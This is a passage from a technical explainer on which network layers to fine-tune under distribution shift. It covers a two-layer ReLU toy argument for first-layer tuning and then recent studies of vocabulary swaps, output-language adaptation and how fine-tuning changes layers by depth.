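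For example, suppose an input has two numbers, *B* is (1, 0) and *v* is 1, so the output is the first number, or zero if that number is negative. If the two numbers are swapped in the new data, changing *B* to (0, 1) restores the correct output. Changing only *v* can't help, because *B* still selects the wrong number. If instead the inputs stay the same and every correct answer becomes its negative, setting *v* to −1 solves the problem, but changing only *B* can't, because ReLU never produces a negative number.

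Full fine-tuning can also reach the solution that changes only *B*, so this does not yet explain why it would do worse. The second part of the argument depends on data being scarce. Without ReLU, the output is *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂), and fine-tuning starts from *v* = 1, *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = 0. The input *x*₂ was always 0 in pretraining but varies in the new data, where the correct answer is *x*₁ + *x*₂. In this illustration, the only new example is (0, 1), with the answer 1.

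First-layer tuning raises *b*₂ from 0 to 1 and gets every input right. Full fine-tuning raises *b*₂ and *v* together and stops when their product reaches 1, at *b*₂ ≈ 0.79 and *v* ≈ 1.27. It fits the example perfectly, but for the old input (1, 0) it now gives 1.27 instead of 1. Adding (1, 0) to the training set would remove the error. Lee and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind, first-layer tuning almost certainly reaches zero loss while full fine-tuning is worse at every point in training. They expect training more layers to be better when data are plentiful, and the first block's lead on the corrupted photographs did shrink as they added images.

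The argument resembles the case for input-tuning, which also repairs the input and leaves the later layers unchanged. An image model processes every patch with one small matrix, so tuning that matrix on a few slides can correct the colours of all slides. But text differs from the two-layer network because retraining a language model's embedding table corrects only the tokens that appear in the examples.

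Replacing each field name with another single token would be a reversible change of the kind in the proof, and new rows would undo it. Pinyin names that split into several tokens don't fit that description, nor does a language with its own word order. That may be one reason Downey and colleagues' frozen layers did so badly in Erzya.

### Tests on language models since 2025

In language models, the closest test of an input-only change is swapping the vocabulary, which changes the tokens but not the text. *TokAlign++* (2026) reports such swaps on Pythia models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights. Training only the parameters tied to the vocabulary did better than training every weight from the start, probably because poorly trained new vectors disturb the well-trained inner layers. Training the vocabulary parameters for the first 50 to 60% of the run and every weight for the rest did best,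 so first-layer tuning helped but was not enough on its own, even for this change.

*AdaptiVocab* (2025) adds new tokens for common word sequences in a narrow subject and retrains both the input and output embeddings. It also compares which other layers to train. On an automatic rating of generated text, training the first and last layers together scored 3.16, training the first two layers scored 3.10, and training the last layers alone fell in between. LoRA scored lowest. The differences among the layer choices are too small to show an advantage for training layers near the input.

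A change of output language behaves like the output changes Lee and colleagues studied. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that training only the last one to five layers of a BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters, 3 to 5% of the total, kept its answers in the right language more than 95% of the time. Learning a preference also looks more like a change of output than of input, but when Zhu and colleagues trained models on preferences, the bottom layer mattered far more than the top one.

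Ordinary fine-tuning of language models changes the early layers least. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, compared the internal vectors of 15 models before and after training. In 189 of 190 standard runs, the change grew towards the output. To test whether larger gradients near the output were the cause, Billa also forced every layer's weights to change by the same proportion. The pattern still held in 10 of 12 cases for models that run their attention and feed-forward steps in sequence, but in only 2 of 8 for models that run them in parallel. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the weights of OLMo2-13B, which hardly changed in the early layers and changed steadily more after the midpoint.

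If unfamiliar text mainly requires changes near the input, full fine-tuning may therefore be slow to make those changes. This remains a guess, because Billa varied the training objective and not the familiarity of the text. Nobody appears to have compared training only the first layers, only the last layers, and all the weights of one language model on inputs graded by familiarity. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) uses a design that would suit such a test, but applies it to robot-control models that take in camera images and written instructions. It changes the look of the scene, the clutter, the objects or the wording of the instruction, one at a time and then all together, and examines how much each region of the model has to adapt.
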